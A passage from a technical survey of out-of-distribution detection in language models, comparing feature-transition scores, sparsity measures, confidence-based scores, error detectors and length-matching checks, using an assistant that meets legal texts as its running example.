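A question about painting a damp wall goes from "home" to "upkeep". With α = 1, this transition has a probability of 49/52, or 0.94, and a score of 0.06. A lease clause that lets the landlord spend the deposit on repairs goes from "money" to "upkeep", with a probability of 3/52 and a score of 2.85. Each of its features appears in half the reference texts, so neither layer looks unusual on its own. But an ordinary question about the price of a new boiler could go from "home" to "cost" and get the same high score.

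The formula also makes the detector sensitive to stray leases in the reference, because p(j | i) depends on what follows feature i and hardly at all on how common i is. Suppose the 120 leases among 6,000 reference texts in the earlier example all activate the same ten legal features at each layer, and no question activates any of them. With α = 0.01, another such lease would score about 2.4, compared with 9.7 if the developer had removed the leases from the reference. The lowest possible score is about 2.3, because ten features follow each feature and share its probability, so the detector would treat the new lease as almost perfectly familiar. Heavier smoothing reduces the problem. With α = 1, the new lease would score about 5.0 despite the stray leases.

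### Do the transitions help?

Shaheen and Mendelson tested this with a cruder score. They listed every feature that appeared among the top ten in the reference and counted how many of a new input's features were on the list. They then repeated the test with pairs of features from adjacent layers and with triples from three consecutive layers. They averaged the results over 12 dataset pairs.

| What the list contains | AUROC | FPR95 |
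|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.845 | 0.445 |
| One-step transitions | 0.916 | 0.390 |
| Two-step transitions | 0.913 | 0.405 |

Pairs of features from different layers clearly work better than single features, but this might have little to do with depth. Many features appear in some reference text by accident, so a list of single features is easy to match. A layer has about 16,000 possible features, but there are over 250 million possible pairs, so a pair is less likely to match by accident. The test can't rule out that pairs from the same layer would work just as well.

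Longer paths don't seem to help. Two more elaborate sequence models reached AUROCs of 0.910 and 0.912 on AG News, against 0.919 for simple transition counts. The SAE matters, at least for this type of score. When the researchers replaced its features with the 32 strongest coordinates of the raw hidden state, the AUROC of the second sequence model fell from 0.912 to 0.753. But this is a crude way to use hidden states, so the result is weak evidence of how a Mahalanobis distance would compare.

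The main comparison is with the likelihood ratio of Zhang and colleagues. All figures are AUROCs, and those for AG News are means over four splits.

| Reference | OOD texts | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
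| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| One AG News topic | Other three topics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD requests | Its OOD requests | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| Five SNIPS intents | Other two intents | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 requests | Its OOD requests | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The ratio performs better on every dataset except AG News. IMDB is again the most relevant dataset for a change of domain, because length helps least there. On IMDB, the smaller model's transition score has an FPR95 of 0.62, compared with 0.007 for the ratio. If OOD is the positive class, as in the paper's other measures, a threshold that caught 95% of the reviews would also flag 62% of the newsgroup posts. The transition score saves the developer a fine-tuning run, but it is much less accurate on this pair.

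The 2-billion-parameter model does worst on CLINC150, whose narrow intents range from banking queries to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson argue that the features are coarser than the intents, so many different requests activate the same features, and the paths of supported and unsupported requests look alike. They call this a fundamental limitation of detectors based on how representations change.

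That conclusion seems too strong. In Barkley and colleagues' tests, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.867 on CLINC150 with an even smaller model. Hidden states can evidently encode the distinction, so the loss may come from reducing each layer to ten binary features. The web-question assistant could have the same problem, because its reference also covers a very wide range of subjects. If so, the detector might flag leases but miss a chatty question about a deposit.

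### Sparser states or more active features?

Two papers from 2026 report findings that seem to conflict about how a model processes unfamiliar input. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, by Jin, Yin and colleagues, finds that hidden states become sparser, while *At the Edge of Understanding* finds that more SAE features become active.

Jin and colleagues take the last token's vector in the last layer and calculate how much of its squared length lies in the largest 10% of its coordinates:

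S(h) = Σ_top h_i² / Σ_all h_i²

If one of ten coordinates is 3 and the rest are 1, the result is 9/18 = 0.5. If all ten are equal, it is 0.1. A higher value means a sparser vector.

Most of the paper's experiments vary the difficulty of a task rather than the source of the text. They use harder math problems, more wrong answer options, statements that contradict what the model has learned, and longer contexts. All four changes made the last hidden state sparser on average in Qwen2.5, and the trends were similar in other models.

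The effect is too weak to use on single inputs. On DeepMath-103K, a set of math problems with difficulty ratings, the correlation between difficulty and S(h) was 0.13 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.27 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in S(h), respectively. In layer 8 of the smaller model, the trend reversed, with a correlation of −0.09.

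Jin and colleagues came closer to a true OOD test by training models from scratch on invented facts linked by logical rules. After 1,500 training steps, the average S(h) in their largest model was 46.4% for facts from the training set, 46.7% for an intermediate set and 47.0% for the hardest OOD facts. The smaller models showed no clear trend. They propose that hidden states first become concentrated during training, then spread out again for the patterns the model masters, and that this spreading remains incomplete for unfamiliar inputs.

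*At the Edge of Understanding* instead counts the SAE features that are active anywhere in a text. In its small eight-layer story model, the count at layer 6 rose by nearly 30% when every word contained a typo. Typos in exam questions also raised the count at layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of that increase may come from the tokenizer, since a misspelled word often breaks into more tokens and each token can activate new features. The story model reads one character at a time, so its result doesn't have this problem.

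The paper also tests changes of writing style, which are closer to a change of domain. It combines the SAE's reconstruction error with the activity of unusual features in an "energy score":

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ z_i log( (1 − p_i) / p_i )

Here s is the median error on the SAE's training data, and p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on 1% of them gets a weight of 4.6, and one active on half gets 0. The mean score was 528 for the familiar stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. The three distributions overlap, and poetry overlaps with the familiar stories more than Shakespeare does. The paper reports AUROCs only for typos. With typos in 20% of the words, the energy score reached 0.815 and Mahalanobis distance 0.762.

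Both findings can be true, even of the same vector, because the hidden state's coordinates are not the SAE's features. Suppose the SAE has one feature in the direction (1, 1) and another in the direction (1, −1). The vector (1, 1) has two nonzero coordinates but activates only one feature. The vector (2, 0) has only one nonzero coordinate but activates both features, since (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). Going from the first vector to the second makes the hidden state sparser and activates more features.

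One paper studied mostly hard problems at the last layer, and the other studied damaged or unusual text at earlier layers. Neither measured both quantities on the same texts, so we don't know how often the two effects occur together. A developer can't assume from either paper that leases will produce sparser states or more active features than web questions. The transition score doesn't depend on the number of active features, because it always keeps ten.

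None of these methods has been tested on the change from everyday to legal text. Jelenić and colleagues came closest with a dataset of patents, but they used it as the reference. Jin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions include some on law, but their experiment changed only the number of answer options.

### What a reviewer could see

The transition score is useful to someone reviewing a flagged contract because it breaks down into named parts. The system could list the least probable transitions with their Neuronpedia labels. If the labels mention obligations and tenancy, the detector is probably responding to legal content. Labels about page numbers or garbled characters may indicate a bad scan, in which case a cleaner copy might pass.

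Shaheen and Mendelson tried something similar on AG News. With business news as the reference, they looked at the science and technology stories that the detector scored as most familiar. Many were about the earnings of technology companies, including one about a quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. The transitions listed for the Gateway story were labeled as involving acquisitions and financial data, which matched its content. The detector's mistake was partly due to the dataset's categories, since the story could reasonably count as business news.

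However, the labels came from the transitions with the highest −log p, which are the parts of the path that looked least familiar, so they can't explain why the whole story scored as familiar. The same list would be right for a flagged contract, because the reviewer wants to know what raised the score.

The labels can also mislead. For a story about Microsoft's messaging software, two of the listed transitions led to a feature labelled as relating to electron interactions and superconductivity. Another SAE might have produced a different explanation, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. The reviewer should therefore see the passage itself next to the labels.

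## Confidence in the answer, and whether a new domain means a wrong one

The scores described so far measure properties of the input, such as its probability or its distance from the reference texts. A detector can instead use the model's confidence in its answer, on the assumption that confidence will be lower for a lease clause than for a question about boiling an egg. This takes little compute, and the simplest versions need reference texts only to set a threshold. But confidence can be high on unfamiliar text and low on familiar questions, and it doesn't reliably show whether the answer is right.

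### Three measures of doubt

Suppose a model has to choose between "yes", "no" and "it depends". It first computes a raw number for each option, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with doubt. Entropy uses all the probabilities, while the energy score uses the logits directly:

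H = −Σ p_k log p_k

E = −log Σ exp(z_k)

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. The probabilities are therefore 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the entropy is 0.52 nats, and the energy is −log 23.8, or −3.17. The table compares this input with two others, whose logits are also invented. In all three score columns, a higher value means the input is more likely to be OOD.

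| Input | Logits | 1 − maximum probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I reheat rice twice?" | 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.52 | −3.17 |
| "Should I get a second cat?" | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1.10 | −2.10 |
| Lease clause, with "Can I sublet?" | 1, −1, −2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | −1.17 |

The cat question is an ordinary web question without a single right answer, so the first two scores wrongly rank it as the most OOD. Each gives the rice question and the lease clause the same score, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Energy separates them here because the lease's logits are all lower. Real legal text might not lower the logits this way, since the usual training objective also depends only on their differences and doesn't constrain their overall level.

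A free-text answer has no fixed list of options, so developers can compute the same measures at each token and average them. They can also sample several answers and measure how much they differ in meaning, known as semantic entropy.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* distinguishes label uncertainty (doubt about the right answer) from OOD uncertainty (doubt about where the input came from). Its main evidence comes from images. Some photographs in the ImageNet dataset fit several labels, so classifiers are often unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. Confidence scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

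The paper also tests a BART language model trained on MNLI's sentence pairs. At the threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs, scores based on confidence accepted more than 95% of SNLI pairs, which is worse than random scores would have done, since those would have accepted 95%.

### Confidence against likelihood on 14 dataset pairs

A change of domain can leave confidence unchanged even in a perfect classifier. Arora and colleagues derive this in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* from their division of an input into semantic features φ_s and background features φ_b. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

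p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b | y) · p(φ_s | y) · p(y) ∝ p(φ_s | y) · p(y)

The background term drops out because it is the same for every label y. By this argument, rewriting a film review in the style of a statute wouldn't change the classifier's confidence that the review is positive. The likelihood p(x) would change, because it depends on both kinds of features.

They then compared the two approaches on 14 pairs of English datasets, 12 with mainly a domain shift and two with a semantic shift. For confidence, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the reference texts and took its maximum softmax probability. For likelihood, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same texts and used perplexity. The table shows seven of the pairs, with AUROCs for detection and the classifier's accuracy on each dataset.

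| Reference | OOD texts | Perplexity | Confidence | Accuracy, reference | Accuracy, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film-review sentences | Yelp business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 0.779 | 0.671 | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | RTE text pairs | 0.946 | 0.787 | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| RTE text pairs | SNLI sentence pairs | 0.812 | 0.451 | 75.1% | 82.0% |
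| MNLI sentence pairs | RTE text pairs | 0.680 | 0.765 | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| Five HuffPost news categories | The other 36 categories | 0.602 | 0.789 | – | – |
| Four DBPedia classes | The other ten classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | – | – |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 domain shifts, with MNLI against RTE as the exception. Confidence did better on both semantic shifts.

The accuracy columns help explain the pattern. A classifier trained on film-review sentences was slightly more accurate on business reviews than on the reference, so there was little reason to expect lower confidence on them. With RTE as the reference, accuracy was seven points higher on the other domain, and confidence tended to be slightly higher there too. The dashes mark the pairs with new classes, where the classifier is bound to be wrong because the right label isn't among the options. For those pairs, low confidence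 is a reasonable sign that the input is OOD.

Arora and colleagues also tested both methods on eight challenge sets, which other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. Both did poorly on most of them. On film reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the verdict, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 and confidence had 0.637. On MNLI premises with "and true is true" added five times, the repetition lowered perplexity's AUROC to 0.196, while confidence stayed near chance at 0.516. Perplexity did reach 0.983 on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written from fixed templates, but confidence reached only 0.550.

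The models in these comparisons have only 110 to 117 million parameters. With a RoBERTa model three times larger, confidence did nearly as well as perplexity at telling IMDB from Yelp, but its performance on the HuffPost news hardly changed. Arora and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier represents some of the background features. If so, the derivation above describes an ideal classifier better than a real one.

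No later study seems to have repeated all 14 pairs with large language models, so it is unclear whether the ranking still holds. Later work has mostly changed the methods that confidence is compared with. For example, Uppaal and colleagues' nearest-neighbor score did better than confidence on a similar division of HuffPost news, so confidence is no longer the obvious choice even for new topics. These results give little reason to start with confidence when the domain changes from web questions to leases.

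### When domain and correctness come apart

A developer may want to catch unfamiliar text or wrong answers. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar domain** | Asked how long to boil an egg, the assistant gives a sensible time. | Asked whether a cat can travel by train, the assistant gives a rule that the railway dropped last year. |
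| **Unfamiliar domain** | Shown a clause that makes rent due on the first of each month, the assistant gives the right date. | Shown a clause in which the tenant indemnifies the landlord, the assistant says that the landlord pays. |

A domain detector should flag both cells in the bottom row, and an error detector should flag both cells in the right-hand column. If the developer counts a flag as correct only when the answer is wrong, a perfect domain detector will seem to raise a false alarm on the rent clause and miss the cat question. If the developer scores flags by domain instead, a perfect error detector will seem to fail on the same two inputs.

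A new domain often makes errors more likely. Ren, Luo and colleagues' summarizer, for example, was trained on BBC news and often failed on CNN articles. The size of the increase depends on the task. Explaining an indemnity takes more legal knowledge than reading a date from a lease.

### Selective question answering

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test of confidence across domains in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a span of words in a Wikipedia passage. Half of the test questions also came from SQuAD, and the other half from one of five other datasets, including trivia, news and Natural Questions. The system could decline to answer, and they measured coverage, the share of questions it could answer while getting 80% of its answers right.

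The model's confidence was misleading when the test questions came from a mix of sources. At a maximum probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets, so a single threshold accepted too many wrong answers from the unfamiliar sources. When all the test questions came from one source, confidence worked about as well as the more elaborate method below.

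That method trains a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer is right. The calibrator uses the passage length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities. Its training data combined 1,600 SQuAD questions with 1,600 from another dataset, which was never the one used in the test.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
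| Maximum probability, with BERT also trained on the extra dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both datasets | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect choice of which questions to answer | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The figures average 20 combinations of datasets. The extra data helped most when it resembled the unfamiliar half of the test. Trivia questions with web snippets as passages improved results on similar questions, but none of the extra data helped much with questions that require combining several facts. A developer concerned with questions about leases should therefore include some legal examples with checked answers, though it would be less certain that the calibrator works on medical notes.

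Declining every question from a new domain would discard many correct answers. BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly and 43% of Natural Questions. Given 1,000 questions from each, a perfect domain detector would reject about 430 that the model could answer correctly and accept about 190 that it would get wrong. It would answer half of the mixture with 81% accuracy, slightly better than maximum probability but worse than the calibrator.

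Domain still matters, because the same confidence corresponds to different levels of accuracy in different domains. The calibrator may have accounted for this by using passage length, which varies a lot between the datasets. Without that feature, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

The accuracy figures somewhat understate how often the model was right, because Kamath and colleagues required an exact match with a listed answer. Of 100 confident "errors" they read from a test on trivia questions, 62 were acceptable answers or differed from the listed one only in where the span began or ended. Answers from an assistant that explains contracts in its own words would need more careful marking, probably with a lawyer's help.

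Questions that have no answer in the passage are a separate problem. Thresholds on the calibrator's score and on maximum probability detected them only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. For example, if a lease doesn't mention pets, a user who asks about them could get a confident answer from the wrong clause.

### Errors within law

Evidence from law itself comes from Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*. They gave court cases to three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and asked for a one-word decision. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the model had to say whether a violation had occurred. In appeals to the Supreme Court of India, it had to accept or reject the appeal. (They call these bail decisions, though the prompt asks only about an appeal.)

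The models were right between 54% and 61% of the time. About 66% of the European test cases were violations, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been more accurate than all three models on that dataset.

For each model and dataset, Santra and colleagues then trained detectors, small neural networks that predict whether the model's decision was correct. The input was a vector from inside the model at the first token of its answer. They tried vectors from the attention component and the feed-forward network that follows it, in both the middle and last layers. On held-out cases from the training split, 38 of the 48 detectors had an AUROC above 0.85. Detectors for Qwen that used the middle layers were the weakest, with one as low as 0.65.

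One of the best detectors had an AUROC of 0.95 on the Indian cases with Llama. On the separate test split, the system answered only when this detector classified Llama's decision as correct. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 84.5%, but the system answered only 43% of the cases and withheld about a third of Llama's correct decisions. When the system reversed the rejected decisions instead of withholding them, it answered every case and its accuracy was 74.9%.

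Reversing a wrong decision always gives the right one when there are only two options, so 74.9% is also how often the detector was right about Llama's decisions. With an AUROC of 0.95, the best threshold would be right about 88% of the time if the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal spread and the classes were the same size. The lower accuracy may be partly because 62% of the training appeals were rejected but only half of the test appeals were.

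The high AUROCs also don't show whether the detectors picked up signs of the model's uncertainty or learned to predict the court's decision themselves. Each was trained on thousands of cases with known outcomes, and the model's internal vector contains information about the case, so a detector could have learned to predict the decision from that vector and compare it with the model's answer.

Either way, these detectors can't show that an input has changed from a web question to a legal text, because the experiments used only legal cases. They separate the two cells in the bottom row of the earlier table. A domain detector for the web-question assistant should flag all of these cases, including those the model decided correctly. The experiments also don't show what score an error detector trained on court cases would give a question about eggs, or whether one trained on Indian appeals would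 work on European cases.

### Can the same scores do both jobs?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that adjustments can't fix scores from an ordinary classifier, because its training gives it no reason to learn what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart. Mahalanobis distance in its hidden states then detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier had not needed to learn how cats differ from dogs.

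Some common remedies have the same weakness. One is to train several models and measure how much they disagree, but with enough training data the models converge and can then agree about unfamiliar inputs too. Another is to train the classifier to be unsure on a sample of outside data. In an image test, this improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered forms of familiar classes. Doing the same with the assistant would mean training it to doubt its answers about leases even when they are correct.

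When a change of domain changes only the style of the text, developers usually want a model to give the same answer. The better they succeed, the less one can tell about the style from the model's confidence. Arora and colleagues' results on film and business reviews fit this argument well.

But most of the experiments use image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. A language model is trained to predict every word of its text, so representing style helps it more than it would help a classifier. Distances between hidden states also separated newsgroup posts from other datasets well, which shows that distance can often detect a change of source in text. The evidence that confidence is a poor guide to the source is much stronger than the evidence that every score from a language model must fail.

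*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD methods to find wrong answers. It treats each next-token prediction as a classification in which every vocabulary token is a class. It compares a language model producing a false answer to a classifier that meets an unknown class and still has to pick a known one.

One of their scores measures how far the last hidden state z is from the point where a different token would win. Each token c has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c, which together give its logit. If ĉ is the most likely token, the distance to the boundary with c is approximately

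D(z, c) = | (w_ĉ − w_c)ᵀz + (b_ĉ − b_c) | / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

If two tokens have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no constants, and z = (3, 1), their logits differ by 2 and z is 2/√2, or about 1.41, from the boundary where the logits are equal. The method divides this distance by the distance of z from an estimated center, then averages the result over the most likely alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. A small average suggests that the answer is wrong.

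These are the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones with Llama 3.2 3B:

| Dataset | Perplexity of the answer | Maximum probability | Semantic entropy | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA, common-sense questions | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.606 | 0.692 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.644 | 0.764 |
| AQuA, multiple-choice mathematics | 0.729 | 0.660 | 0.647 | 0.762 |

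The boundary distance does best on all three datasets, but only by a modest margin, and it still puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order on the easiest one. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as many answers to web questions are.

The experiment compares right and wrong answers within the same dataset, so it doesn't test whether errors come from unfamiliar inputs. The method also doesn't use a declared reference. For Llama 3.2 3B, the estimated center is the origin. In a test of a related score on CSQA, replacing the origin with the mean of the dataset's own training examples lowered the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.628. The results support using the geometry of OOD detection to find some errors. They don't show that the same score would flag a question about a lease clause when the model answers it correctly, and an error detector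 shouldn't flag a correct answer.

Whether an error detector needs hidden states depends on what other information it has. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses the prompt, the answer's text and format, its token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model had to recall the catalog number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The second was multiple choice.

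| Task and model | Output signals | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

For Llama, hidden states added 0.004 to the AUROC for recall and 0.039 for multiple choice. Reading Qwen's hidden states a different way raised its gain on recall from 0.002 to 0.004. A detector for Qwen reached 0.983 on that task using only the catalog number, which left little room for improvement. Some catalog numbers appeared in both the training and test data, so the detector could have memorized which ones were invented.

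Li and colleagues' results therefore support the view that hidden states contain some extra information about errors, but that a high AUROC for hidden states alone can exaggerate how much they add. In the legal experiments, Santra and colleagues did not compare their detectors with one that combined output signals, so we don't know how much looking inside the model helped. The cybersecurity and legal experiments each stay within one field, so they don't measure whether any of these signals can detect a change of domain.

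## Checking that the detector has found the domain and not the length

A high AUROC shows that a score separates two sets of texts, but not which difference between them the score depends on. Web questions and legal documents differ in subject and style, as well as in length, citations, headings and sometimes the prompt template around them. A detector that responds to only one of these surface differences can still do very well on a test set. It may then miss a lease clause that a user retypes as one plain sentence, or flag a long question about a family holiday.

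In the worked design for the web-question assistant, about 80% of the test questions have fewer than 20 tokens, while more than half of the contract and opinion passages have at least 80. A detector that only counted tokens would reach an AUROC of about 0.96, if texts in the same length range count as ties.

A detector can pick up citations such as "§ 14(b)" and headings in capital letters almost as easily as length. Format is part of a domain, so the detector may use these features, but it shouldn't depend on them.

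If the developer wraps the questions in the live system's prompt template but feeds in the legal passages without it, the template alone separates the groups. Wrapping both still leaves a length effect when the detector averages the vectors of all the tokens, because a 30-token template makes up 75% of the input for a 10-token question but only 7% for a 400-token passage. Averaging over only the user's own tokens avoids most of this effect.

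The developer can check for these shortcuts in order, starting with the cheapest test.

### Baselines that need no language model

The first baseline scores each input by its token count. Saghir ran it on safety data in the first version of *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, then titled *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs*. The four main tasks were to tell toxic chat messages from harmless ones, jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety rules) from ordinary prompts, spam from legitimate text messages, and hate speech from other tweets. The harmless texts served as the reference. The study used six open-weight models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-0.6B.

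Token count alone reached an AUROC of 0.919 on spam and 0.874 on jailbreak prompts. A detector's score of 0.90 on the same spam data is therefore not evidence that it detects anything beyond length.

The second baseline is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Developers usually apply TF-IDF weighting, which multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer texts, so "indemnify" gets a larger factor than "the". *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) gives a version that needs no OOD examples. It averages the weighted counts over the reference texts and takes the cosine between that average and the counts of a new text. The OOD score is 1 minus the cosine.

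A classifier can score well on some benchmarks using only word counts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a linear classifier on TF-IDF counts of single words and word pairs, and it reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data without any hidden states. The classifier needed labelled texts, and its AUROC on toxicity fell from 0.904 with about 5,000 of them to 0.836 with 500.

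On other data, language models do improve detection. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) tested a TF-IDF detector on film-review sentences and CLINC150 requests, and features from a transformer did better on both. The TF-IDF detector accepted an out-of-scope request about who sells Dixie paper plates, which the transformer-based detectors flagged. However, it flagged a question about algebraic equations that one of the transformer-based detectors missed.

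The test can still be valid if a bag of words does well, because vocabulary is part of legal style. If it detects leases as well as Mahalanobis distance does, the developer can use it without running a language model. A good result for token count is more worrying, because a short clause can't be identified as legal text by its length.

### Matching the two groups by length

A detector can beat the token-count baseline and still get most of its score from length. Length matching, as in the worked design, tests this directly. Saghir divides the texts into ten ranges of token count, with about the same number of texts in each, then randomly discards texts from the larger class in each range until the two classes are equal.

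Controlling for length can greatly reduce a score's performance. In the revised paper, one score that Saghir adapted from earlier work falls from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreak prompts. Another falls only from 0.890 to 0.828 on spam, so most of its signal doesn't come from length.

The first version also applied the nearest-neighbor score to Qwen3-0.6B's averaged input and output vectors. The input vectors are the ones the model looks up for each token before the first layer.

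| Task | Average tokens, ID and OOD | Input vectors, raw | Input vectors, matched | Last layer, raw | Last layer, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | 32 and 83 | 0.651 | 0.467 | 0.692 | 0.659 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 103 and 331 | 0.759 | 0.389 | 0.745 | 0.684 |
| Hate speech | 27 and 28 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.522 | 0.530 |
| Spam | 21 and 51 | 0.680 | 0.442 | 0.861 | 0.939 |

Matching the two classes by length removes the apparent signal from the input vectors on every task where their lengths differ. Most of the signal remains at the last layer, and on spam it grows. Hate speech serves as a control because its two classes have almost the same length, and matching barely changes the results there.

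Saghir also tested one change of topic, with world news from AG News as the reference and science and technology stories as OOD. After matching, the last-layer score reached 0.924 and perplexity only 0.539. The AG News result is the most encouraging for a domain detector, although all the stories come from the same kind of source. The TV score, which tracks changes in distance between layers, averaged 0.524 on the four safety tasks.

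Some scores depend on length by construction. Self-attention gives each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it, and these weights add up to 1. At position t there are t weights, so their entropy can't exceed log t. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the maximum is

(1/T) Σ log t ≈ log T − 1

With causal attention, the maximum average attention entropy is 1.5 nats for a 10-token question and 5.0 for a 400-token passage. A higher maximum doesn't force the actual entropy up, but in Saghir's tests the correlation between average attention entropy and length was between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value. After matching for length, entropy had an average AUROC of 0.527, where 0.5 is chance.

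### Other evidence on length

Research on related problems has found the same bias. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) examined eight ways of measuring a model's uncertainty about its answers. To compute an AUROC, they had to label each answer as right or wrong, and they tried seven automatic ways to do this. When the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity with a reference answer, counting the tokens in the answer was competitive with methods designed to measure uncertainty. The length-based measures ranked last when another language model judged the answers, which was the labeling method that agreed best with human ratings.

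The cause was that answer length biased both the scores and the labels. Some methods tended to give longer answers higher doubt scores, and word-overlap measures tended to mark those answers as wrong. Santilli and colleagues prove that random labelling errors only add noise, while errors that correlate with the score systematically raise or lower its AUROC. In a domain test, the labels are correct because the developer knows where each text came from, but they still correlate with length.

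The classes in a detector's training data can also differ in length. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) found that human and ChatGPT texts often differ in length unless the prompts specify a word count, and that this difference affects detectors trained on them.

Length also changes the vectors. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The comments, authors and topics stayed the same, but a measure of how similar their vectors were rose from 0.452 to 0.612 in the embedding model BGE. Longer comments lay closer to the direction that all the vectors shared. Subtracting the average vector didn't fully remove the dependence on length.

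Differences in length can also raise the AUROC. In Saghir's jailbreak data, length made the input vectors of OOD prompts look further from the reference, which is why matching the prompts by length lowered the AUROC so much. A developer can't predict the direction of the effect and has to measure it.

### What matching costs

Matching leaves fewer texts and, as in the worked design, a different population from the live traffic. Saghir's smallest matched set had 118 texts, 59 in each class. At that size, an uninformative score would fall between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of tests, so the spam result of 0.530 can't be distinguished from chance.

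Matching lengths within ranges is approximate. If the top range runs from 200 to 512 tokens, the ordinary prompts in it may cluster near 200 and the jailbreak prompts near 500. The developer should run the token-count baseline again on the matched texts. It should score close to 0.5 if the lengths are well matched.

Cutting the same legal passage to 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens is a second way to check for the effect of length, and it doesn't discard any passages. Every cut starts with the same words, so a score that climbs steadily as the cuts get longer is responding at least partly to length. Saghir did this with reference texts cut to between 32 and 512 tokens. Two candidate features, which measured how much of each layer's update came from attention, correlated with length at 0.63 and 0.71. Because cut texts often stop mid-sentence, this test complements length matching but doesn't replace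 it.

### Stripping the format and changing the legal source

Length-matched passages can still give themselves away by their format. Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, compared a detector based on the structure of BERT's attention with one based on the vector of its first token. For the first detector, they treated each token as a point, placed tokens closer together when one attended strongly to the other, and recorded how the points joined up as they allowed longer links. The reference was HuffPost headlines and abstracts about politics and entertainment. These AUROCs use Mahalanobis distance and BERT without fine-tuning:

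| OOD texts | Attention structure | First-token vector |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.940 | 0.799 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.563 | 0.897 |
| HuffPost business news | 0.543 | 0.638 |

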